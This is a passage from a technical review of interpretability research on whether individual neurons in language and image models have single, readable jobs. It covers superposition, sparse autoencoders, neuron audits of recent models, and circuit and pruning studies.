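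Such errors went unnoticed because the scoring method used five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but the explanation is "2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5 per cent.

The audit was strict in that it counted any activation above zero. A neuron with one clear meaning at high activations and several at low ones would score badly, even if the weak activations had little effect on the model. Huang and colleagues also ran swap tests and found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their explanations. Because they changed one neuron at a time, this is strong evidence against a single neuron controlling the concept, but weaker evidence against the neuron being one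 of many that contribute to it.

### Rating neurons against SAE entries

Bricken and colleagues compared neurons with the entries of an SAE. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, then trained an SAE with 4,096 entries on those neurons' activations. They divided each unit's range of activations into 11 equal intervals and sampled texts from each, so that they wouldn't judge a unit only by the texts that activated it most.

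One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, scored 412 intervals from 162 units without knowing which came from neurons and which from the SAE. He rated how well a single explanation fitted both the texts and the unit's effect on the output. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median interval from an SAE entry scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In a separate test, Claude used explanations to judge which tokens a unit made more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for SAE entries and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

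Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which one SAE entry was active. The entry's direction had sizeable weights on 27 neurons. The single neuron that matched it best was less specific and responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

The evidence that this model's neurons are hard to read is strong, although only one person did the ratings. It is much weaker evidence about large models, because this model has only 512 neurons to handle all of its text, and the toy models predict that neurons become polysemantic under such heavy pressure to share them.

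### Neurons that recur between training runs

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, reasoned that a neuron representing something important might reappear when the same model is trained again from another random start. They compared neuron activations on 100 million tokens across five such training runs of GPT-2. For each neuron in one run, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. They subtracted the best correlation with random directions from each of these correlations and averaged the results. They called a neuron universal if this average was above 0.5.

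Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model passed, compared with about 4 per cent in the small one. Most of the neurons that passed had a clear meaning. Some responded to a single letter of the alphabet, to a comma just before the current token, or to medical text. Others made a particular group of tokens, such as years, more or less likely. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study of five GPT-2 models, reports that over 80 per cent of universal neurons stayed universal at later stages of training and that ablating them significantly raised the loss.

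Gurnee and colleagues took the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. But a neuron can have one clear meaning without recurring in other training runs. Suppose one run produces a single neuron for French, while another produces four, each active on a different quarter of French tokens. All five have a clear meaning, but the first neuron's correlation with any of the other four is at most 0.5, so the first neuron fails the test for universality. The share of universal neurons is therefore better evidence about how consistently training divides up features than about how many neurons are polysemantic.

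The study also found that the ten-copy example is plausible. Universal neurons often had near duplicates in the same model, including 105 that responded to the marker at the beginning of a text. However, few had nearly identical weights. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that the apparent copies might share a frequent feature but differ in their rarer ones, or that the model might combine several noisy estimates of the same feature into a better one.

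### The turn to SAEs

Each study had gaps, but together they made neurons look like a poor basis for explaining language models. Researchers interpreted the studies differently in 2026, but at the time SAEs seemed the natural next step. Gurnee and colleagues proposed repeating their experiments on SAE entries.

Bricken and colleagues first tried to build models without superposition, including some in which only one neuron could be active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic. They explained this with an example of a single on-or-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2,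 or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even without superposition. They concluded that changing the architecture could not make language models fully monosemantic, and that it was better to separate the features after training.

Templeton and colleagues then scaled SAEs up to Claude 3 Sonnet. They used the residual stream, partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer and so takes less compute. They showed that a large model contains many readable directions, but they did not test whether its MLP neurons share features. About 65 per cent of the entries in their largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so its size overstates the number of features found.

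Researchers also used random networks as a control for SAEs. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. Many entries responded to a single token, and the others made little sense, so the team concluded that training had created the richer structure in the original. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Entries from trained networks had clearly better explanation scores in the smallest models, but in larger ones the scores for trained and random networks were often similar.

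SAE entries from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. An entry that is active only on the word "nature" is easy to explain and scores well, even if the network has learned nothing. A high explanation score, for an SAE entry or a neuron, is therefore not enough to show that training produced the feature or that the model uses it. This does not overturn the ratings by Bricken and colleagues, who compared neurons and SAE entries within the same trained model and also checked their effects on its output.

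## Do most neurons in current language models have one job?

The studies that made neurons look hard to interpret used GPT-2, the Pythia family and a one-layer transformer, all small or old by 2026 standards. In October 2026, Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project on GPT-2's neurons, argued that researchers can understand most neurons in current models. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and blames the earlier confusion on old architectures and weak tools, not superposition. Cammarata starts with image models, which supplied the best-known examples of neurons with unrelated jobs.

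### The cat-and-car neuron

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual interpretation, given in AISafety.info's introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons*, is that the neuron represents two unrelated features, since cats and cars had nothing relevant in common as far as anyone could tell.

Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Fox faces, some rising flames and jets of water also activate it strongly, and soft, round shapes suppress it, according to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay.

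Researchers may have missed the V shape because of how they used feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image step by step to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. An article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), explains that the training images contain many cats and dogs, so the program tends to add whiskers and fur. Cammarata's team restricted the program to activation patterns that real images produce, and also looked at what suppresses the neuron most.

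The interpretation of another famous example has changed in the same way. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature across unrelated neurons so that later neurons could recover it from the combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. The supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, and they pass the signal to the circuits for both cars and dogs. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit that fits the original description.

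The case for superposition in image models is weaker without these two examples, but there is still evidence for superposition from toy models and from the Pythia neurons that jointly identify "social security" and also respond to many unrelated phrases.

### Better architectures and fewer neurons

Early researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata compared that network with ConvNeXt, a newer design with residual connections, which let information pass around a layer as well as through it. The two networks were of similar size and learned from the same images, but 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in ConvNeXt's last layer were easy to interpret. So a shortage of neurons cannot fully explain InceptionV1's confusing layers. Cammarata thinks problems with the architecture made them overflow.

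Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. In a more extreme experiment, Cammarata cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. That layer has no residual connection, so information could not bypass it. One of the ten neurons replaced about ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered a variety of round shapes. None of the ten responded to a mixture of unrelated features.

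This is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. The toy models predict that features share neurons when they are rare and independent, but curves are probably common in photographs, and curves at neighbouring angles are closely related. Toy networks that ran out of room for common features dropped the less important ones and merged those that occurred together. A layer with ten broad shape detectors therefore fits both accounts. A better test would be to shrink a layer that handles thousands of rare and unrelated features, such as the names of people and towns.

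*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, another early image network, captured less of what the network does than principal components did and were harder to interpret. This agrees with Cammarata's view that older architectures are messier, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim that even the old networks were never really tangled.

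### Recursive generalization

Many neurons in current models still respond to more than one thing. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that already detects one thing starts to detect something related during training, then something related to that. One language-model neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

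高 gives the example of a neuron that first detects fields of yellow rapeseed. It might then start responding to other yellow things, to round objects, to dogs standing in the fields and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only its responses to dogs and broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic, although each step made sense.

Superposition and recursive generalization both allow one neuron to respond to several things, but they differ on which things those are. In superposition, two features can share a neuron with little interference if they rarely occur together, whether or not they are related, and many pairings are about equally good. Recursive generalization predicts that the things a neuron responds to are related and were added one after another. Cammarata watched neurons develop during training and reports this pattern everywhere, including in the least interpretable neurons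 of an InceptionV1 retrained with its original architecture.

But a long enough chain can connect almost any two concepts. Researchers could check for this by pairing concepts at random and measuring how often people or AI agents find an equally convincing chain between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing every explanation against a specific alternative, and random pairing would be a suitable alternative here.

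Recursive generalization could also be one way superposition arises. If every neuron in a layer had two related jobs and later layers used them separately, the layer would represent twice as many features as it has neurons. That is superposition by the usual definition, but it would be easier to interpret than superposition in which each neuron's jobs are unrelated, because knowing one job would help a researcher guess the other.

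### What the 90 per cent counts

Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. About 90 per cent of its neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Results were roughly similar in mixture-of-experts models and in much larger models such as Kimi K3.

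These are percentages of poles, not neurons. If 90 per cent of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, 81 per cent of neurons have one main job on each pole. Many of those neurons may still have two unrelated jobs, one on each pole.

The figure also can't be compared directly with the 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 neurons that Cammarata says the OpenAI project could interpret in 2023 by its most generous measure. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives a matching count of 5,203 out of about 307,000 neurons for which GPT-4's explanations captured more than half the variance in activation. A neuron with one job can fail this test because GPT-4 described it poorly, so the two figures don't show how much more common single-job neurons have become.

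Cammarata says the percentage depends on how many of a neuron's weaker activations one includes. One neuron in the audited models responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam-age technology. The table gives made-up numbers for such a pole, which is active on 1,000 tokens with strengths up to 10. The last column uses the midpoint of each range.

| Strength of activation | Tokens | Subject of the text | Share of total activation |
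|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 50 | The Titanic | 19% |
| 4 to 8 | 150 | Other voyages | 38% |
| 1 to 4 | 300 | Steam engines and similar technology | 32% |
| Below 1 | 500 | No clear subject | 11% |

A rater who reads only the texts with activations above 8 finds one job. A rater who reads everything above 4 finds either one broader job or two related ones, and one who reads everything above zero finds that half of the texts look random. The strongest texts in this example also account for only a small part of the neuron's total activation.

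How researchers set the threshold also matters. Suppose they always examine the 3 per cent of tokens on which a pole is strongest. If the pole is active on one token in 10,000, this sample includes all of its activity and a huge number of tokens on which it is inactive. If the pole is active on 30 per cent of tokens, the sample includes only the strongest tenth of those tokens. A threshold at half the pole's maximum would treat the two cases quite differently. Cammarata opposes using one standard for all neurons and prefers to trust each neuron's natural range.

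The other choice is what to count as one job. Cammarata gives the example of closely related idioms in two languages, which one rater might count as one job and another as two. The judgement also depends on what the observer knows. In a comment on the LessWrong post, a reader imagined a researcher who knows little physics and studies a direction that tracks entropy, a measure of disorder. The direction responds when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it is polysemantic.

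Automated tools can make the same mistake. One reported that the Titanic neuron had unrelated jobs, but the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next, which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata says that apparently unrelated jobs almost always turn out to be related on closer inspection, and that in small samples examined more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judged by their strong activations. But if researchers re-examine only the neurons that seem to be mixtures, that percentage can only rise. They would also need to check whether neurons that first seemed to have one job have others that the tool missed.

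Cammarata doesn't put much weight on the exact number, and added it because early reviewers wanted a rough guide. inneratom-ai announced a labelling study in November 2026 to test it.

### From jobs to modes

In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's job by how the model uses it. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and looked for three problems that could make neurons unusable: a neuron might have no identifiable role by itself, respond strongly to too many different things, or be impossible to describe precisely enough to predict its behaviour.

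To identify a neuron's roles, researchers traced the subcircuit involved when it activates, which contains the earlier neurons that drove the activation and the later ones that used the result. They then clustered similar subcircuits into modes, each representing one kind of computation.

Suppose a neuron responds to both "Denver" and "Aspen". If similar earlier neurons activate it in both cases, and later neurons use its output to predict words about Colorado, the two cases belong to one mode. The same word can also belong to two modes if the model uses it differently in different texts.

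Most neurons had either a single mode or one that affected the model far more than the others. The rest had only a few modes that mattered. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One that mainly responds to Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Since "Colorado" and "tornado" look alike, this could be recursive generalization through spelling, but the rare mode would still be a problem for anyone using the neuron to detect texts about Colorado.

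Clustering always produces some number of groups, so finding only a few modes means little without a comparison. The paper uses random directions as baselines. If random directions had one dominant mode as often as neurons do, the result would reflect the texts or the clustering method rather than anything special about neurons. The comparison is particularly important for subcircuits because the neuron and the random direction sit between the same earlier and later neurons.

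### Can a description predict a neuron?

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. A judge model then predicted from the description alone whether the neuron would activate in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.

A neuron's description can fairly easily pass a test that uses random text. If a neuron responds only to the Titanic, "ships" is too broad a description, but it would still separate most of the passages that activate the neuron from random ones. A harder test uses near misses, such as passages about other ships.

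DeepTech深科技 describes a test of this kind that Cammarata reported on 200 randomly chosen neurons. Agents used the descriptions to write new texts that should activate a neuron and similar ones that should not. For the descriptions that the researchers could evaluate, 76 per cent of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11 per cent of the similar texts. If the two groups were equally large, the descriptions correctly predicted whether a text would strongly activate the neuron about 82 per cent of the time. They are therefore useful but miss some of the boundaries of what a neuron detects.

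A further test asks whether a description can replace the neuron. Researchers remove the neuron, which raises the model's loss, and then supply activations that a judge has predicted token by token from the description. The score is

recovered share = (L₀ − L₁) / (L₀ − L₂),

where L₀ is the loss without the neuron, L₁ is the loss with the predicted activations, and L₂ is the lowest loss that this kind of replacement could achieve. Tigges and colleagues recovered 73 per cent, using predictions for the range in which the neuron is strongly active. The percentage refers to the damage that could be repaired. If perfect predictions could repair 80 per cent of all the damage, for example, a score of 73 per cent would mean repairing 58 per cent of it.

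This is better evidence than a correlation between predicted and real activations, because it gives most weight to the errors that affect the model's output. It also shows that the descriptions leave out something the model uses.

Finally, agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. To do this, they needed to know what activates a neuron most strongly. But a polysemantic neuron could pass this test just as easily, since a text only has to trigger one of its jobs. Of the tests described here, the near misses and the repaired loss give the best evidence about how complete a description is.

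### Judging a neuron by what it adds

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what neurons contribute to the model's output. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

A neuron always adds a multiple of the same output vector w, so only the size and sign of its contribution can change from text to text. The neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel has two unrelated triggers but makes the same contribution for both. A neuron could add two unrelated concepts at once only if w contained both. The other rows in this table are invented.

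| What activates the neuron | What it adds | Judged by trigger | Judged by output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts about the Titanic | "ship" | One job | One concept |
| A password cracker and a Gospel | "John" | Two jobs | One concept |
| Texts about the Titanic | "ship" and "Thursday" | One job | Two concepts |
| Texts about the Titanic and cake recipes | "ship" and "Thursday" | Two jobs | Two concepts |

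Whether to judge a neuron by its output or by its triggers depends on the purpose. A researcher studying how a neuron affects the next word can start with its output. Using the neuron as a detector requires knowing what triggers it, because a detector for the Gospels based on the "John" neuron would also respond to text about password crackers.

The output view tests only part of what people usually mean by one job. A neuron could add "John" in fifty unrelated situations and still pass. It could also pass if its positive pole promotes one concept and its negative pole another, because it never adds both at once. Shone and Dunlap's 1 per cent refers to sampled cases and Cammarata's 90 per cent to poles, so the two figures aren't complements.

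The result also depends on how well researchers can read w. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much small changes in one set of numbers change another. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many positions in text to get one linear map per layer, which researchers can use to turn a vector into the concepts it promotes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, point out that very noisy gradients from some positions corrupt the average. Their improved version mostly discards the noisy groups and filters out spurious tokens.

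An average could also hide a use that occurs only in rare contexts. Suppose later layers treat part of w as a sign of sarcasm, but only in film reviews. If film reviews make up 1 per cent of the texts averaged, the effect appears at a hundredth of the strength it has in film reviews.

Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with some kinds of superposition. If a neuron helps to compute several unrelated features, and later layers use those features separately, its output vector usually has to contribute to each. Shone and Dunlap's test should detect this when there are two clear concepts. It is less suited to the all-pairs construction described earlier, in which each neuron might serve more than a thousand pairs of features. Such a neuron's output vector would mix so many directions that it might look like noise, with no two recognisable concepts.

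### The same meaning in different layers

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Earlier work had suggested that a model represents the same concept differently from layer to layer. If that applied to neuron outputs, a vector that means "John" in layer 10 might mean something else in layer 20, and researchers would need a separate dictionary for every layer.

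Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretation by taking the vector a neuron would add in its own layer and adding it in another layer. If the vector still pushes the model towards "John", it has kept its meaning. It could plausibly do so because every layer adds to the same residual stream, and nothing automatically changes that stream's coordinates between layers. Later layers could still learn to rewrite the stream, so this needed testing.

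When neurons have stable meanings, it's easier to compare them across layers and to see when several contribute to the same concept. These neurons may still activate on different inputs, and the directions that represent the concepts may not be at right angles to each other.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports experiments that use neurons without training any additional tools. Neurons chosen for both what activates them and what they output generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

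### Do weak activations carry the shared features?

The main dispute is about activations well below a neuron's maximum. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, a neuron's secondary features appeared mostly at these weak activations, and the same could be true of language models.

Cammarata accepts that neurons respond weakly to a wider range of things, but says that these are usually related to the neuron's main job. A neuron for Donald Trump, for instance, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect on later computation when they are in the top or bottom 3 per cent of their range of activations. They also found that zeroing more than nine tenths of the activations, starting with the weakest, damaged the model only modestly.

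That second result is important because it comes from testing weak activations together. Activations that are negligible individually can still matter as a group. If 100 neurons each contribute 0.05 in the same direction, together they contribute as much as one neuron contributing 5.

A weak activation can also have a strong effect without help from other neurons. In the asymmetric motif, for example, a large output weight makes up for a small input weight. Researchers therefore have to measure effects on the model as well as activation strength. In a language model, the output vector of a neuron with this motif would have to contain both features, and Shone and Dunlap rarely found such vectors.

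Together these results make it unlikely that weak activations account for most of the model's performance on ordinary text, but they don't show whether weak activations matter for rare features. An average rise of 0.05 nats in the loss could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere, or from a rise of 5 nats on one token in a hundred. The second pattern would mean that some specific ability was badly damaged.

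Weak activations could also be interference from features that overlap in the residual stream, in which case removing them would do no harm and might even help. Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by zeroing a neuron's weak activations on the texts where they should matter. For the Titanic neuron, they would check whether this hurts the model's predictions more on texts about steam engines than on texts about other subjects. If many neurons contribute to the same subject, researchers would have to zero the weak activations of the whole group.

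### Rare uses and untested texts

Researchers face a similar problem when they choose the texts they use to describe a neuron. If one in a hundred of a neuron's strong activations belongs to a second mode, a random sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them. If one in a thousand does, the chance is 90 per cent. Researchers can therefore establish a dominant mode easily, but they need far more data to show that the neuron has no other important mode.

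testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Tigges and colleagues used and suggests several other kinds. They include random words, system prompts, attempts to get round a model's safety training, glitch tokens that make models behave strangely, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. Researchers often want interpretability to warn them about behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where ordinary text may be a poor guide. The post also proposes a sensible minimum standard: an explanation of the model's internals should predict its behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

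The agents' synthetic texts can activate neurons more strongly than any text in the original sample. But the agents write them from a description of the known modes, so the texts are unlikely to reveal a mode that the description leaves out. To find such modes, researchers would have to collect strong activations on unusual texts first and then check whether the existing description covers them.

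### Splitting neurons and counting features

Some neurons may still be easier to understand in pieces. ROTATE, a method published in 2026, splits individual neurons into several directions. This can help because a neuron's weight vectors can be sums of parts with different meanings. If w = d₁ + d₂, where d₁ promotes "ship" and d₂ promotes "Thursday", two short descriptions are clearer than one description of the sum. Tigges and colleagues allow for such neurons, and their modes also divide a neuron's behaviour into parts. The disagreement is mainly about how many neurons need to be split and whether researchers should start from the neuron or from the pieces.

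Evidence about single neurons also cannot establish whether a model uses superposition. The post on LessWrong describes several ways for neurons to be polysemantic without it. Features might not line up with neurons, or a network might represent some information nonlinearly or memorise facts in a dense code with no separate features. Training can also leave two rare features on one neuron, even when separate neurons would work better, because errors on inputs with both features barely affect the loss.

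The post nevertheless predicts that superposition will explain a substantial share of polysemantic neurons, and it gives no concrete example of a polysemantic neuron in a real model without superposition. The reinterpreted neurons in InceptionV1 are now candidates for such an example, though a neuron that detects V shapes was arguably never polysemantic.

Superposition can also occur when every neuron has one job, because the neurons' outputs still have to share the residual stream. Linsefors expects this combination, and the audits of Qwen3-32B provide no evidence against it. Testing for superposition within the MLP itself would require counting how many separate features later layers can read from the neurons, including the offshoots that Cammarata groups with a neuron's main job.

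## How many neurons does one prediction need?

Even if most neurons have one main job, explaining a prediction still means examining every neuron that contributes to it. Estimates of that number range from about 200 to nearly 300,000, mainly because the studies differed in what the neurons they kept had to reproduce.

### Measuring a circuit

Researchers usually find a circuit by giving every unit an attribution score, keeping the k units with the highest scores and ablating the rest. They repeat this with different values of k to see how few units can reproduce the behaviour. Arora and colleagues (ICML 2026) did this for subject-verb agreement, using test sentences from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025). After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, a model should give "have" a higher probability than "has".

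Let m be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. Two measures compare the circuit with the full model:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

completeness = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m_circuit is the value with only the circuit intact, m_rest the value with only the circuit ablated, and m_none the value with every unit ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because without the circuit the model should do no better than with every unit ablated. Suppose m is 5 for the full model and 1 with every unit ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.6 and the rest of the model 1.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

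Completeness measures whether a circuit leaves out backups. In the earlier example with ten copies of a French signal, a circuit containing one copy has a faithfulness of 1 if ablation means setting a unit to zero. But its completeness is also 1, because the other nine copies work just as well without it. Only a circuit containing all ten copies has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

Arora and colleagues mostly ablated units by setting them to their average over the test sentences. All the sentences in a set have the same form, so these averages can already give later layers the information that a verb comes next. The circuit therefore only has to supply what varies between sentences, which is whether the subject is singular or plural.

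### Agreement with about 200 neurons

The benchmark has four sets of sentences. In the simplest, the verb directly follows the subject, as in "The parents are". In the others, a phrase or clause separates them, or the verb is inside a clause with its own subject. For each set, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the circuit and 40 new pairs to test it. Each pair had one sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural subject.

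In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has 458,752 neurons, and the method counts each one once per token position. A six-token prompt therefore has about 2.75 million units, of which the circuit contains about 200.

Circuits built from SAE entries were no smaller than those built from neurons. If anything, the comparison favoured SAEs, because their circuits could include each SAE's error term, which neuron circuits don't need, as a single unit. The error term is everything in a layer's activations that the SAE fails to reproduce, so it can carry a lot of information.

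The neurons also had recognisable roles. Arora and colleagues looked at a 500-unit circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries. Neurons in the middle layers responded to plural nouns at the subject's position, in several languages. Just before the verb, neurons in the last layers dealt with the verb's form, and one of these was active before forms of "be" in English, Italian and Dutch. The scores fell off quickly, and at the position just before the verb the highest was about five times the twentieth.

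Neurons stayed competitive with SAE entries in two Gemma 2 models, even against an SAE with four times as many entries. In Llama, neurons also remained the sparsest choice when the researchers had no paired sentences to compare, and when they set ablated units to zero. But the tests still used short sentences built from templates. Faithfulness also divides one average by another, so a circuit that produces 1.5 times the full effect on half the sentences and only half the effect on the rest would still score 1.

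### Why earlier neuron circuits were larger

Earlier circuit studies often used "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the MLP's output, the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the neurons inside the block and got circuits about 100 times smaller.

They attribute the difference to the privileged basis. If a single neuron carries the plural signal, a circuit made of activations needs only that one unit. But the neuron's output vector usually has some weight on all 4,096 channels of Llama's residual stream, so a circuit made of output coordinates may need thousands. The same computation can therefore look localised or distributed, depending on whether the researcher builds the circuit from activations or output coordinates.

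The rest of the gap came from the attribution method. Earlier work mostly used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs and can be noisy in deep models. With that method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues closed the gap with RelP, which needs only one backward pass.

RelP treats parts of the model's nonlinear steps as constants while it calculates gradients. Swish(z), for example, is z multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, and RelP holds that factor at its current value. It does the same with the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. This changes how RelP divides credit for the model's output, but not the output itself.

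A gated neuron needs one more correction because it multiplies two quantities. If they are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but multiplying each by its own gradient gives attributions of 3 × 2 and 2 × 3, which add up to 12. RelP halves both so that they add up to 6. Without this step, the attribution would double every time a path passed through a gated MLP.

Because the method holds the attention weights constant, it assigns no importance to a neuron that affects the output only by changing those weights. This can't have mattered much for agreement, since Arora and colleagues tested the final circuits on the original model and found them nearly perfect. On a separate benchmark that ranks whole attention heads and MLP blocks, RelP only tied with a simpler gradient method on average.

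Circuit size also depends on how the model was trained. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from OpenAI, measures circuit size by finding the smallest circuit that reaches a chosen loss on a task. Models trained with few nonzero weights had circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same overall loss. Each neuron in the sparse models can read from and write to only a few channels, which discourages training from using more neurons than a concept needs. Ordinary training has no such pressure, so a large circuit may use more neurons than the task requires.

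### Capitals, sums and opposites

For questions that take more than one step, Arora and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt. One of their 50 questions asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. After excluding 12 neurons that were active on everything, they kept every neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5 per cent of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, which left 257 neurons. A lower threshold would have given a larger circuit, so 257 is not a minimum, unlike the figure for agreement.

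The researchers picked 23 neurons with informative descriptions from the 257 and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's answer in the way their labels suggested. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling the sixth group, labelled "state", did not change the top answer. The researchers chose the factor separately for each group, which made it easier to find an effect.

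A single neuron can change an answer even when hundreds contribute to it. In most of the 50 questions, varying the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group between zero and twice its normal value could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

Addition gave some of the clearest examples of specialised neurons. Across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the researchers found at least one neuron for each last digit whose attribution separated sums ending in that digit from the others. For the digit 1, the best neuron's attribution ranked a random sum ending in 1 above a random other sum 99.9 per cent of the time. As a control, they looked for neurons that track remainders after division by numbers other than 10, and found a few for 2 and 5, which divide 10, but none for 3, 7 or 9. Neurons for the tens digit were less precise and may only track the rough size of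 the sum.

Most of the automated descriptions of these neurons did not mention arithmetic. One neuron for sums ending in 7 was described as relating to years in texts on US presidents and history. The neuron may usually activate on years ending in 7, but a researcher who searched the descriptions for arithmetic would have missed it.

The last digit of a sum needs few neurons, but other parts of a computation can take many more. Arora and colleagues asked a model for the opposites of six words in nine languages. They found hundreds of neurons that strongly reflected the language of the prompt, and tens that reflected the word or its scale, such as temperature. No single neuron controlled the output language, and none represented "opposite" in general. In another test, the model had to infer a user's gender from remarks about their habits. Some neurons closely tracked the inferred gender, but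 the model did not represent it at a fixed position in the text, which makes it hard to find.

Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to read easily. They want better ways of grouping neurons, which would make the number of groups matter more than the number of neurons.

### Pruning by strength

A circuit for agreement has to preserve one choice between two words. Tigges and colleagues asked how many neurons a model needs to keep its predictions on ordinary text almost unchanged. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks. Another block, the shared expert, processes every token.

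In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations (7.8 per cent) and set the others to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. If the original loss was 2 nats, it rose by 0.058 nats, and the probability the model assigns to the correct token fell by about 6 per cent on a typical token.

The 7.8 per cent excludes the shared expert, whose neurons were all kept. inneratom-ai calculated that with the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons. This is consistent with a shared expert of 512 neurons, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the figure to 12 per cent for the same rise in loss, because weak neurons in the shared expert can then be removed too. All these percentages exclude neurons in experts that the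 router did not choose.

Some models show the same thing without pruning. *BitSparse* (2026) measured activations in Nemotron-H, a model with 8 billion parameters whose neurons use a squared ReLU and can therefore output exactly zero. On average, 93 per cent of the neurons were at zero, and this share barely varied between batches of text. In a much smaller model, the share rose from about 50 per cent at the start of training to 82 per cent. The starting figure is expected in a random network, where about half of the neurons' inputs are negative, so the increase came from training.

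### A smaller share but more neurons

The figures from Tigges and colleagues come from one model. inneratom-ai repeated the pruning test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen of these are dense, meaning that every token passes through the same MLP blocks. For each model, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons had to be kept on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent.

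In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

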